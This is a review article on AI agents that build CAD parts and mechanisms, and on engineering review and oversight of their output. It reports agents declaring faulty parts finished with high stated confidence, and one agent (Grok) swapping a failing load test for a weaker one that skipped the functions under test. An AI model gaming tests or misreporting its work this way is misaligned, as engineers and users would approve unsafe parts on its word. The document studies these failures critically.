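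An agent that sees the measurements may still not act on them. DeepSeek built a flanged bushing whose 20-millimetre bore should have run the full 30 millimetres but stopped after 15. The program reported the bore's length, and the agent noted in its last message that this was half what the request required, but it then declared the part done with a stated confidence of 60%.

### Confident claims and hidden features

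That 60% was unusually low. The agents had to state how likely it was that the part met every requirement, and the single-shot agents answered 97% on average, although only 64% of their claims were correct. Across all conditions, the agents' average stated confidence in silent failures was 93%. A user who accepted only parts with a stated confidence above 90% would probably still receive many of the wrong ones.

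In the measured condition, the figures became more informative for Haiku and DeepSeek, whose failed attempts tended to have lower figures than their correct ones. Sonnet had no failures in that condition, so this comparison wasn't possible. Qwen's figure was 100% almost regardless of the outcome. Users can't tell from a single answer whether a model's figures are informative, so the figures are of little use unless someone has tested that model on parts with known results.

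Looking at the part may not help much either. The most common faults among valid but wrong parts were missing or wrongly sized internal features, such as a counterbore (the recess for a bolt head) cut to the wrong depth. From the side, the half-drilled bushing looks like a correct one, and its outer dimensions are right. A view down the bore or a section through the part would show the fault immediately. Checking the volume would also reveal it, because the missing half of the bore leaves about 4,700 cubic millimetres of extra material.

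Rodrigues and colleagues argue that visual review tends to miss such features, but they didn't test any reviewers. The failures are also less clearly concentrated in these features than they first appear. Of the 31 silent failures in the three conditions, 13 were L-brackets and six were counterbored plates, and many of the L-brackets had the disputed depth, which anyone could find by measuring. How often engineers would catch the rest is unknown. Automation bias could make them catch fewer, since the part comes with a confident statement that it is finished.

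The researchers' checks missed some of these faults at first. Haiku produced an 8-millimetre plate whose four holes stopped after 5 millimetres, and it passed because the grader measured the holes' radius and position but not their depth. After the researchers added stricter checks, 18 of 519 stored attempts changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. Seventeen of the 18 were silent failures, which was more than a third of all the silent failures in that collection.

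### Measurements, pictures and small gaps

CADSmith also returns measurements to the agent, and adds pictures. Barkley and colleagues tested three versions of it on 100 requests of increasing difficulty. They also reported mean shape error as a Chamfer distance, but on a different scale from ProCAD's.

| Version | Code ran | Median shape error | Mean shape error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Sonnet | 95% | 0.55 | 28.37 |
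| CADSmith without pictures | 99% | 0.48 | 18.19 |
| CADSmith with pictures | 100% | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The typical part barely improved. As with ProCAD, almost all of the gain came from removing a few very bad results. The full system accepted 88 of the 100 parts on the first attempt, so the correction loop matters mainly for the other 12.

The pictures made the greatest difference on the 25 hardest requests, where the mean error was 49.68 without them and 1.42 with them. But a few extreme parts dominate these means, so a rerun could give quite different figures. A part can have the right volume and outer dimensions but the wrong shape, and the measurements CADSmith used, such as volume and the number of faces, can't always reveal the error.

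CADSmith built a frame for a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, that passed both kinds of check at the first attempt despite small gaps between the arms and the central hub. The frame's volume overlapped almost perfectly with the reference. If an arm is 10 millimetres wide and 5 millimetres thick, a 0.2-millimetre gap detaches it but removes only 10 cubic millimetres, so the volume hardly changes and the gap is nearly invisible in a picture of the whole frame. If the gaps in CADSmith's frame went all the way through, counting the separate solids would have revealed them, as the stricter grader used by Rodrigues and colleagues does.

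### Code that runs but makes the wrong shape

The oldest measure of success for these systems is whether the code runs. In *Text2CAD-Bench*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) show why this is weak evidence of the part's quality. They collected 600 requests at four levels. The first three levels range from simple shapes to parts with sweeps, lofts and freeform surfaces, and the fourth covers practical designs such as medical and consumer products. They let each general-purpose model retry up to three times after an error.

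GPT-5.2 failed to produce a valid part for 11% of the simplest requests, 20% at the second level and 68% at the third. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate rose from 20% at the first level to 70% at the third. These failures are obvious, but a valid part can still be wrong. Text2CAD, a smaller model trained specifically for CAD, failed to produce a valid part for only 2% of the third-level requests, but the volume of its parts overlapped with the correct volume by an average of just 4%. A company that chose its software by how often the code runs would therefore have chosen the model with the least accurate parts.

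The wording of the request also affected the results. Wang and colleagues wrote each request in two styles, one describing the finished shape and the other listing the modelling steps. GPT-5.2 failed on 11% of the simplest parts when given the description and on nearly 20% when given the steps. On the most complicated parts, it came closer to the correct shape when given the steps. But that finding is based on a third or fewer of the attempts at those parts, because the researchers measured the shape only when the code ran.

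### Results from late 2026

All the figures so far come from models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the percentages don't reliably predict how a current model will perform. ProCAD's strongest competitor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, Text2CAD-Bench used GPT-5.2, and Rodrigues and colleagues ran most of their attempts in June 2026.

*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested newer language models as agents in September 2026. The agents had to build 100 parts as editable CAD models in the program FreeCAD, and could run their code and revise it. Each part received a single score from 0 to 100%, based on its shape and the accuracy of its dimensions. A part could earn partial credit, so the score isn't a success rate.

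| Task | Best model | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Build a part from text | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% |
| Build a part from text, then a modified version | GPT-6 Astra | 44% |
| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing | Claude Opus 5.5 | 85% |

The three tasks used different parts, so the table doesn't prove that drawings are easier than text. But a drawing removes some ambiguity, because each dimension line shows where a measurement starts and ends. A drawing of the L-bracket would have settled whether the 40 millimetres included the wall.

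Long specifications remain difficult. One request, for a plate with a lattice of triangular openings, listed 86 dimensions. Fable 5.1 got all of them right, but Astra missed 7, Opus 5.5 missed 12 in its one scored attempt, and nine of the 13 systems scored zero. The grading may be too harsh in some cases, because a dimension also counts as wrong if the grader can't find it in the model of the part. But even an agent that gets each dimension right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 86 right only 42% of the time.

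Checking a part's dimensions can also miss errors in its shape. On a connector with 44 dimensions, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed every dimension check but scored only 0.27 out of 1 for shape. A user who checked only the dimensions would have approved both parts. The shape score gives no credit for volume if the error reaches 1%, so it doesn't show how serious the differences were.

These tests also don't measure whether a part works. *CAD-bench*, a set of 17 tasks from a 2026 workshop, includes threaded pairs and gear trains, and warns that a part's code can run and render a shape that resembles the request while the part still fails mechanically. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test whether 46 mechanisms worked, including clamps, locks and alarm clocks. Their requests described what each mechanism had to do but left the design open.

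| What the agent had | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements, with checks of its own choice | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| A simulator as well | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 |
| Required tests of every function, with pass or fail only | 0 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Required tests of every function, with detailed results | 22 of 46 | 19 of 46 |

The agents often chose tests that left out part of the job. Astra had a simulator but no required tests when it built an alarm clock. It ran the timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately, but never tried setting the alarm, letting it ring and stopping it while the clock kept time. In the finished clock, one wheel overlapped the alarm lever. When a test of a ratchet screwdriver under load stopped working, Grok replaced it with a shorter test that no longer checked the drive or the return stroke.

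Part of the improvement in the last row may come from preparation for the final evaluation, because the required tests followed the same templates. The detailed results clearly mattered too, since agents with the same tests did far worse when they learned only whether they had passed. Astra had no successes in that condition, but some of its runs were unfinished. In one successful repair, the model Fable 5.1 had built a gripper that let its workpiece tip over on release, so the second grasp missed it. The test measured 0 newtons of force, and 10 were required. Fable widened the contact pads and the support, and the next version passed.

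Pictures made little difference to Astra, which solved 22 mechanisms when the agent building them could see images and 20 when it couldn't. This is consistent with the CADSmith result, because Astra had tests of every required function, while CADSmith without pictures had only a few general measurements. Pictures are probably most useful when the other checks are weak.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues state how often the agents reported a wrong part as finished, so nobody appears to have published this silent-failure rate for the strongest late-2026 models.

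## Questions, sketches and plans that help users think

An agent can also ask questions while the engineer does the design. In the 2025 bracket study, 15 of the 20 designers worked with a voice agent that followed their work and spoke up with questions and suggestions. They scored an average of 3.5 out of 5, compared with 1.0 for the five who worked alone.

### A person behind the agent

Gmeiner and colleagues simulated the agent using the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which participants believe they are using a working system while a hidden human operator controls it. The operator watched the designer's screen, listened to the designer think aloud, and typed messages that a synthetic voice read out. Designers learned about the operator only after the final interview. The method lets researchers test a kind of help before anyone has built it, but the results describe what a skilled person can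 do, which may be more than software can.

Each kind of support went to a different group of five designers. One agent only asked questions, even in reply to requests. Another offered a planning document and a board for sketching forces, made suggestions, answered factual questions and highlighted buttons on the screen. The same researcher played both agents. For the last five designers, four generative design specialists from Autodesk operated the agent and chose how to help. None of the operators could directly tell a designer what to do.

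| Support | Scores | Mean score | Correct load case | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 4.0 | 3 of 5 | 56 min |
| Planning and sketching, with suggestions | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.2 | 2 of 5 | 82 min |
| Autodesk experts | 1, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3.4 | 3 of 5 | 43 min |
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 of 5 | 59 min |

Support of some kind almost certainly helped. All five designers who worked alone scored 1, as did only one supported designer. If support had no effect, random assignment would produce that split about once in 2,600 times. The evidence that support helped designers get the load case right is weaker. Eight supported designers got it right and no unsupported designer did, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

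The three supported groups can't be ranked. If one designer in the questions group had scored 1 instead of 5, that group's mean would have fallen by 0.8, which is the gap between the highest and lowest means among the three groups. The groups' membership also differed, since everyone in the questions group was a student, while four of the five designers helped by Autodesk's experts were working professionals.

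The operators also knew the task well. The researcher's guidelines listed the mistakes that designers had made in 2023, such as wrong load cases and blocked bolts, and the scoring checked for many of the same mistakes. The study shows that someone who knows the mistakes people make on this bracket can steer them without giving the answer, but nobody has such a list for a new part. The designers also didn't do a second task alone, so it's unclear whether they learned anything they could use without the agent.

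### Questions about the real engine

One student added room for a socket wrench after the operator asked how the bolt clearances would affect "the assembly and servicing of the bracket". The message didn't mention a wrench. The student already knew how a mechanic tightens a bolt, but Fusion's input fields hadn't prompted them to use that knowledge. In the interview, the student said they preferred the question to a direct answer because different parts need different kinds of maintenance.

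Another question led a student to correct a reversed load case. The operator asked which side of the bracket held the engine's weight, the bolt connections or the damper connection. To answer, the student had to picture the engine and the ship, and then saw that the loads were at the wrong end.

Questions also helped after the solver had run. When the operator asked what might have made the solver produce those shapes, the student who had put the forces and supports on the wrong sides checked and corrected them. The student later scored 5.

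Gmeiner and colleagues found that questions worked especially well when they made designers imagine the bracket in use. Thinking aloud wasn't enough by itself. All 20 designers did it, including the five who worked without support.

Designers in the questions group heard 118 questions, about 23 each, but only about 6 per designer led to a new consideration that the researchers could see or hear. One participant independently guessed that "25% of the questions actually helped", while others said they would rather hear a redundant question than miss something important. Designers answered about half of the questions immediately. Otherwise, they often finished what they were doing first, and sometimes fell silent to think.

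The number of new considerations predicts the quality of the part poorly. Across the 15 supported designers, its correlation with the final score is about 0.2. One student had eight new considerations and scored 2, while another had two and scored 5. A single question about the right support can matter more than several about materials.

### Drawing the forces before entering them

A free-body diagram shows each force on an object as an arrow. If the object is at rest, the forces F and the turning moments M must each add up to zero:

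ΣF = 0 and ΣM = 0

Suppose an engine presses down on a bracket with 12,000 newtons, shared equally by three bolts, and the load is centred 100 millimetres to one side of the damper. The diagram has three downward arrows of 4,000 newtons each. To balance them, the damper connection must push up with 12,000 newtons and resist a moment of 12,000 × 0.1 = 1,200 newton-metres.

The engineer then has to translate the drawing into Fusion's terms. The arrows from the engine become loads, and those from the damper become a fixed constraint. An engineer who is about to constrain the bolt rings as well has to explain what would physically hold them still, but the drawing shows only an engine pushing down.

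In the planning group, the operator shared a board with outlines of the bracket and asked the five designers to sketch the forces on it, which they all did. One mechanical engineer sketched a feasible arrangement but entered a different one in Fusion. The operator pointed out the mismatch, and the engineer corrected the load case and scored 5. The operator could catch the error because the sketch recorded what the engineer had meant separately from what was entered in Fusion.

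A sketch can't expose a mistake that the designer believes is correct, because the designer will repeat it in the sketch. Only two of the five designers who drew a diagram ended up with a correct load case. The few designers who found surplus supports by sketching in 2023 already knew that something was wrong.

The planning document was less useful than the sketching board. It listed 27 points, including access for maintenance and installation. Two designers went through it quickly, three spent 3 to 10 minutes on it, and only two came back to it later. One of the three who spent longer on it still submitted a bracket with too little room for the bolts. A broad reminder about "access" is easy to agree with and forget. A suggestion to run Fusion's preview helped another designer more, because the preview immediately showed that the bolts lacked clearance.

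Of this agent's 196 messages, 101 visibly helped designers with the task or the software, but only 16 (8%, although the paper reports 0.06%) led designers to consider something new about the design. The comparison with the questions group is unfair, because many of the 196 messages were answers to designers, who sent 82 messages themselves. Counting messages also misses any thinking that designers did while sketching.

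### Help that failed

The undergraduate who applied a force to a fixed face was using the agent that only asked questions. The operator noticed the error and asked the student to explain the intention behind it. The student gave an explanation, found it convincing, and left the load case unchanged. Explaining something aloud can expose a contradiction between two things a person knows, but this student did not know that the support would absorb the force, and explaining could not supply that fact.

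Another student in the same group had a correct load case until the operator asked what would happen "if the load cases were set up incorrectly". The student took this as a hint and made the load case worse.

That was a reasonable inference. Suppose a designer is 80% sure of a load case, and expects the agent to ask such a question about 90% of wrong load cases but only 30% of right ones. On hearing the question, the designer should become only 57% sure:

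0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.57

If the agent asked every designer the same question at the same point, the question would contain no hint, and the designer could stay 80% sure. This is a good argument for the "reflection checkpoints" that Gmeiner and colleagues propose for when a designer moves from one step to the next, such as from loads to obstacles.

Direct correction also failed. The planning agent repeatedly told two designers that their load cases were wrong and suggested specific changes, but both followed their own intuition. One of them, a doctoral student, later praised the agent's explanation that the loads were cancelling out as "good feedback to modify the constraints", yet the student's submitted load case was still wrong. Users' satisfaction with an agent is therefore weak evidence that it has helped them. Expert help didn't guarantee success either, since one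 designer who had it scored 1.

### When to ask and when to tell

In the 2023 study, Gmeiner and colleagues paired six more newcomers with three peer guides who had already worked with the tools. Three of the newcomers worked on the bracket and three on the bottle holder. The guides had no script. They gave step-by-step instructions when a designer was stuck on a setting and asked questions such as "Is that what you envisioned?" when a run finished. They also drew on the shared screen, circling features and adding arrows.

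The guides listened for phrases like "I don't know", "maybe" and "I assume", and often stepped in when they heard one. The doctoral student who hoped Fusion was splitting his load evenly had used such a phrase, but he was working without a guide. Gmeiner and colleagues suggest putting a checkbox marked "???" beside each input, so the software could show doubtful entries again when a result looks odd.

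The designers valued this help, but the study doesn't report whether their brackets met the requirements.

The cases suggest that the choice should depend on what the designer lacks. A question suits someone who has the relevant knowledge but hasn't applied it, as in the socket wrench case. Someone who doesn't know how the software treats an entry needs to be told. For example, a designer can't work out that Fusion applies the full force to every selected face by thinking about engines. Gmeiner and colleagues also cite research on learning suggesting that reflection may help only people who already have enough knowledge or instruction.

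A firm but wrong belief is harder to deal with. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, a 2026 paper on novice interaction designers, points out a weakness of reflective questions, which is that the agent asks the user to think harder without taking an opposing position. But the planning agent did take one, and two designers ignored it. A test might have been more persuasive. If all of a force acts on a fixed face, doubling the force does not change the displacements elsewhere in the part. A designer who saw this in a stress analysis would have trouble explaining it away.

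*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a summary of a research workshop, describes a learning tool that lets students switch between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question". It also raises the problem of motivating people to use a system that deliberately slows them down. A switch lets people choose the help that suits their experience, but those who don't know they are wrong have little reason to choose the questions.

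### What designers say aloud

An agent can choose between asking and telling only if it has some idea of what the designer is trying to do. In *Lost in Translation*, Cheng, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) tested how much a listener learns from designers who think aloud. Ten designers spent 30 minutes modelling in Fusion without generative design. Five started a product of their own and five continued someone else's model. Ten experienced CAD users then gave feedback on the recordings. Two of them reviewed each recording, one with sound and the other without. The designers later rated all 483 pieces of feedback.

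Much of what the designers said doesn't appear in a CAD file. Only 35.5% of their utterances described what they were doing. Another 29.4% gave reasons or requirements, 14.5% expressed difficulties and 12.3% assessed the work so far.

Without the sound, reviewers sometimes misread the screen. One designer paused to measure a real bolt, and a reviewer who couldn't hear him thought the designer might have noticed a mistake. The reviewer who could hear him advised using a standard fastener from a supplier's catalogue instead of relying on the measurement. Another designer had said at the start that he would 3D print his part, but the reviewer without sound said it couldn't be manufactured. The designer thought the reviewer had milling in mind.

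Hearing the designer made the most difference to feedback about the product itself, such as its purpose, shape and manufacture. Designers working on their own products found 62% of this feedback helpful when the reviewer had heard them, compared with 28% when the reviewer hadn't. Advice about software commands and modelling strategy was useful either way.

The size of that difference is uncertain because it comes from only five designers. At least some of them could also tell which reviewer had heard them, which may have influenced their ratings. No one tested whether the feedback led to better parts. The designers rated recommendations with reasons as helpful 86% of the time, but explanations without a recommendation only 32%. These ratings show what designers like to receive, but the doctoral student who praised the advice about cancelling loads still submitted a faulty load case.

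Designers also leave out things they know. After hearing the feedback, one realised he hadn't mentioned how he would make the part or why he had chosen such a large tolerance. Another said if he had to explain everything clearly, he would get through perhaps 5% of the work. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest that future tools ask about the product and its manufacturing method at the start. Listening can't reveal a requirement the designer has never thought of, so an agent would still need to ask questions like the one about servicing.

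### Replacing the hidden operator

*Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro, 2025) describes SocraBot, an agent that used a language model for part of the operator's job. SocraBot sent the designer's speech and images of the screen to GPT-4o, which wrote questions, design suggestions and software tips. A researcher still decided when to request a message and whether to send it. Ten new designers attempted the bracket, five with each of two versions.

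In the first version, the model had to identify the designer's current stage and write a message in a single step. It often got the stage wrong, which made the message irrelevant. The second version split this into two steps, so the researcher could correct the stage before the model wrote the message.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Correct load case | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
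| Messages per designer | 17 | 12 |
| Messages that prompted a new consideration | 10 of 85 (12%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

The second version did about as well as the human operators had. A quarter of its messages prompted users to consider something new, the same share as in the questions group. The first version talked a lot but barely helped. Its users scored only slightly above the 1.0 that unsupported designers scored in the earlier study.

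In the second version, the researcher overrode the model's choice of stage about half the time. GPT-4o could therefore write useful messages once someone told it what the designer was doing, but it couldn't reliably work that out itself. The researcher also had more practice by then, which may have contributed to the better score. The test shares a weakness with the earlier study, because the model's instructions described the common mistakes in this task.

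Gmeiner and colleagues also found that messages that read well in a table were hard to judge without seeing what the designer had just tried. They built a tool that replays recorded sessions and generates a new message at any point. The tool helped them improve the instructions, but a recording can't show how a designer would have reacted to the new message.

GPT-4o is now old, and its successors may be much better at following a designer's work. As of late 2026, however, no published study seems to have tested an agent on the bracket task without a human choosing when it speaks. Other working systems handle narrower jobs. Yuan and colleagues' ProCAD asks questions before it builds a part, so it doesn't need to watch anyone work. *PointAloud* (2026) combines speech with pointer movements to help people inspect and annotate architectural floor plans.

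*Supervising Ralph Wiggum* (2026) applies the idea to a design agent instead of a human designer. One agent generates and revises designs in a loop, and a second agent helps it monitor its reasoning, partly to keep it from fixating on one solution. This could improve the designs, but the engineer who has to approve the part no longer gets the questions.

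## How engineering review and responsibility can be arranged

Whoever approves a generated part needs a description of what the part must do from a source other than the design study. Otherwise, if the study uses the wrong load or omits a clearance, the reviewer may check the part against the same mistake. The reviewer can get this description from the engine's documents, a free-body diagram or the mechanic who will fit the part. This takes time, though, and people use AI design tools partly to save time.

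### A review of one bracket

Suppose the engine bracket supports 1,200 kilograms. Before opening the design file, the reviewer reads the engine's documents and calculates a weight of about 11,770 newtons. When the ship rolls to 20 degrees, the weight also has a sideways component of 11,770 × sin 20° ≈ 4,000 newtons, and the ship's acceleration can add to that, so the bracket needs at least one more load case.

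The reviewer then compares these figures with the file. If the file applies the full weight at each of three bolt holes, the supports push back with about 35,300 newtons, three times too much. The total can look right even when a force acts on a fixed face, so the reviewer also calculates the force passing through an imaginary cut between the bolts and the damper. That force should be 11,770 newtons, but it will be almost zero if a support at the bolts has absorbed the load.

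Next, the reviewer lists what a mechanic has to do, such as inserting each bolt, tightening it with a socket and removing it years later, and compares the list with the obstacle geometry. All of this can happen before the solver runs. After the run, the reviewer measures the exported part and analyses it under the independently derived loads.

| Step | Errors it can catch | Estimated time | Evidence |
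|---|---|---|---|
| Derive the loads from source documents | Wrong force or unit, missing load case | 1 hour | Inferred |
| Compare them with the study's loads, supports and reactions | Duplicated or cancelled loads, surplus supports, swapped ends | 15 minutes | Partly tested: an operator who compared a sketch with the file helped one engineer correct a load case |
| List assembly and service needs | Blocked bolts, no room for a tool | 20 minutes | Partly tested: a question about servicing led one student to add socket clearance |
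| Measure the exported part | Shallow holes, excess size, detached pieces | 10 minutes with a ready-made script | Tested on language-model agents |
| Run FEA with the independent loads | A part too weak for its real job, local stress peaks | 2 hours | Partly tested: the researchers' own analysis failed nine of 20 brackets in 2025 |
| Record who judged what, and from which source | A step that everyone skipped, later reuse of a wrong study | 15 minutes | Inferred |

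The times are rough estimates for a simple bracket and an experienced engineer. No study seems to have tested the whole sequence. Gmeiner and colleagues did much of the same work when they scored the brackets, but they already knew the task's common mistakes, so an ordinary reviewer would probably miss more.

An engineer with no colleague to derive the loads can at least write them down before opening Fusion, although any mistaken belief about the engine will then affect both the written loads and the ones entered in Fusion.

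### Checkpoints while an agent builds the model

Reviewers can also inspect a model while it is being built. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this in *Human-Enhanced Loop Modeling (HELM)* (2026) on finite element models of concrete bridge barriers, the walls that stop vehicles from leaving a bridge. Language-model agents wrote scripts for two commercial analysis programs. The researchers divided the work into 22 checkpoints, such as drawing the cross-section, placing the steel bars, selecting the points that a support holds, and applying the load.

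At each checkpoint, a person gave an instruction and inspected the result on the screen. The agent passed if its script ran and the model matched the design. After a failure, it received the error message and could try once more. If it failed again, the researchers ran the correct code so they could still test the later checkpoints.

| Share of 20 barrier designs passed | First attempt | With one retry |
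|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 40% | 80% |
| Supports and loads | 45% | 90% |
| Materials | 100% | Not needed |
| All 22 checkpoints | 20% | 75% |

Small error rates compound quickly over 22 steps. If an agent has a 93% chance of passing each step, independent of the others, it completes all 22 only about 20% of the time. Raising the pass rate per step to 98.7% raises the completion rate to 75%.

Wang and colleagues classified 31 errors. Fourteen were geometric, such as leaving out the closer spacing of steel bars in one region. Thirteen were errors in algebraic logic. For example, an agent reversed the limits of a range when selecting points in the model. A script with such a mistake can still run, but a support or load may act in the wrong place or nowhere. The remaining four were calculation errors and wrong data types.

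The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from human judgement. No agent got a second attempt without a person's help, so some of the gain may come from trying again. The researchers had the correct code for every step, which a reviewer of a new part wouldn't have. They don't report how long the inspections took, but if each one took two minutes, 22 inspections would take 44 minutes per model. The agents used Llama 3.1 70B, an old language model, so newer ones might need fewer corrections.

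The checkpoints tested whether the agent followed the engineer's instructions, but not whether those instructions were correct. For the bracket, a checkpoint after the supports and loads are defined would help most if the reviewer checked the loads against the independent load calculation.

### What an approval establishes

Tan (2026) argues in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a signature accepting work at a checkpoint doesn't establish that the work is correct, partly because automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. Tan proposes dividing a project into small units and deciding separately how to accept each one. For example, an automatic check might suit a generated shape, while an experienced person has to judge whether the supports are realistic.

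For each unit, the engineers record the requirement, the rule they use to check it, the supporting evidence and what happens if the work fails. The rule can differ from the requirement. For example, the requirement "the mechanic can tighten the bolts" might become the rule "a cylinder 16 millimetres wide above each hole is empty". A design could pass this check and still leave the mechanic too little room. Tests or a proof can show that a program applies the rule correctly, but someone still has to judge whether the rule captures the requirement.

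If a reviewer looks only at what the automatic checks leave out, nobody checks a requirement that is missing from both the reviewer's list and the automatic checks. A record for the bracket should therefore list every known requirement beside the person or program that checked it, so that a blank next to "wrench access" is easy to see.

Tan also separates several properties that people easily confuse when they trust an established tool:

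- Repeatable output means that the same inputs, settings and software version give the same result. A study with a force of 1,200 newtons can produce the same weak bracket every time.
- Validation evidence for a solver includes benchmarks and comparisons with experiments. It supports the claim that the solver calculates what it should, which is narrower than validating the model of a particular part.
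- Formal tool qualification is a recorded process under a particular standard. A long history of reliable use doesn't amount to qualification.
- Model adequacy means that the supports, simplifications and type of analysis suit the question. None of the other properties guarantees it.

Aviation has a formal tool qualification process, DO-330, which the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises in Advisory Circular 20-115D. Tan describes it as covering tools for airborne software. The level of qualification depends on how the tool could affect the software's life cycle and on the software level of the item it supports. DO-330 therefore doesn't directly settle whether an engineer may rely on a generative design tool to shape a physical part, such as a metal bracket.

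Tan tried the framework on an aluminium wing spar, a main structural beam inside a wing. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program, and an automatic gate ran 23 geometric and validity checks on the shape it produced. Tan had first tested the gate on 32 cases, including deliberately altered versions of a reference program. The generated part passed on the first attempt. We can learn almost nothing from one success about how often the model gets such parts right, but the gate would have applied the same checks to a bad part.

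The stress analysis was less conclusive because refining the mesh changed the result by more than the 5% limit Tan had set in advance. The highest relevant stress in the spar's flange rose from 182.6 megapascals on the previous, coarser mesh to 246.5, a change of 26% of the finer result. Although the higher figure was only 53% of the yield strength, the software withheld a pass and referred the question to a person.

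The peak appeared where the load entered the tip of the spar. Tan had written an exception for a similar peak at the root but had overlooked the tip. Because the limits were already fixed, Tan couldn't quietly adjust them to suit the result. The case is a useful demonstration, but it covers only one run, and the person who designed the framework also made the human judgements.

### Starting the analysis without the AI's answer

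Seeing an AI's analysis before doing their own may narrow what reviewers notice. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) models this narrowing, the "shadow" of the title, for safety analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could cause harm. Siddique proposes four causes: the AI's list shapes how engineers see the problem, checking it leaves less time to look for omissions, people doubt findings that the AI didn't make, and managers shorten the schedule because the AI was fast.

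The model measures quality Q as the share of all safety issues that the final analysis identifies. If one person reviews the AI's list, the expected quality is:

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × a × t × q_h

Siddique sets q_AI, the share that the AI finds, at 0.65; q_h, the share that the person would find alone, at 0.85; and t, the share of the normal time available, at 0.6. The factor a, which combines the first three causes, is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. The result is 0.68, so the person and the AI together find less than the 0.85 that the person would have found alone.

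Siddique compares this with three other arrangements, but the worked examples for those three leave out the loss of time. The table shows results for all four, calculated from Siddique's formulas with and without that loss.

| Arrangement | Full time | 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then one person reviews its list | 70% | 68% |
| One person first, then AI suggests additions | 90% | 67% |
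| Three people and AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% | 85% |
| People do the analysis, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% | 50% |

Working before seeing the AI's list has a large advantage when everyone has the full time, but the advantage disappears if one person has 40% less time. Siddique expects managers to allow more time when people work separately. That may be true, but the benefit then depends on managers allowing it.

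Siddique states that the parameter values are illustrative, and some of the calculations need correcting. Siddique says an AI must find 74% of the issues before the review-only arrangement matches a person working alone, but the paper's formula gives about 84%. The formula for separate work also gives only 84% for one person and the AI at full time. That can't be right, because the person would find 85% alone, and adding the AI's findings can't reduce the total.

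The model also assumes that someone who spends 30% of the effort on independent search finds 30% as many problems. People often find the obvious problems first, so the real loss could be smaller. The model also counts every missed problem equally, whether it would cause a scratch or a death.

The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. A cautious reviewer of the bracket would write the load calculation and service list before opening the file, and only then ask an AI agent what is missing.

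### Professional responsibility

Professional bodies in the US hold the engineer responsible for AI-assisted work. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considers one such case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An engineer used an unfamiliar AI tool to draft groundwater infrastructure plans and gave them only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required.

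The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain "responsible charge", although using the tool was not unethical in itself. Responsible charge means active involvement in the engineering from conception to completion, so reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in their design doesn't qualify. The board also wrote that AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work".

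An engineer who defines the loads, supports and clearances in Fusion clearly takes part in the design, but someone who types one sentence and looks over the resulting bracket has a weaker claim to have done so. The board compares AI to an engineering intern and says the engineer should give it guidelines and constraints and challenge its recommendations.

The opinion is less clear about disclosure. Its discussion says the AI's contribution warranted disclosure, but its conclusion finds no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it. It still recommends that engineers consider telling clients when AI plays a significant role.

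State rules can be more specific about records. In North Carolina, the licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) make licensed engineers fully responsible "regardless of the degree of AI assistance". Engineers must also keep detailed records, including calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs. *Ethics Program 2026* (2026) presents the state's rule on responsible charge as requiring that the engineer have authority to change or reject work throughout its development. An engineer who first sees a design when it is ready to sign would have trouble meeting that standard.

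These rules apply to licensed engineers, and many people who design manufactured products in the US don't need a licence. Taking responsibility for a design also doesn't give an engineer the knowledge needed to check it. For example, an engineer can accept full responsibility for a bracket without knowing that a force on a fixed face has no effect.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers a design tool

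European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias.

This article probably doesn't apply to an ordinary generative design tool, because it covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* classes AI as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the AI is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. In the second, the AI has one of the listed uses in sensitive areas.

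The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of the regulated product. A tool used to design a bracket is not part of the bracket, so it seems to fall outside this description. The listed high-risk uses include infrastructure, but the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* refers to safety components in its management and operation, not to tools for designing its parts. Some solver-based programs may not count as AI, since the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that not every software application does.

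The narrower reading is more convincing because the Act's definition, even after the July amendment, refers to a component of a product or of an AI system, and the program that shaped a bracket is not a component of the bracket. A wider reading is still arguable because the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a badly designed bracket could injure someone, though it excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation. The guidelines are also only a draft and predate the amendment.

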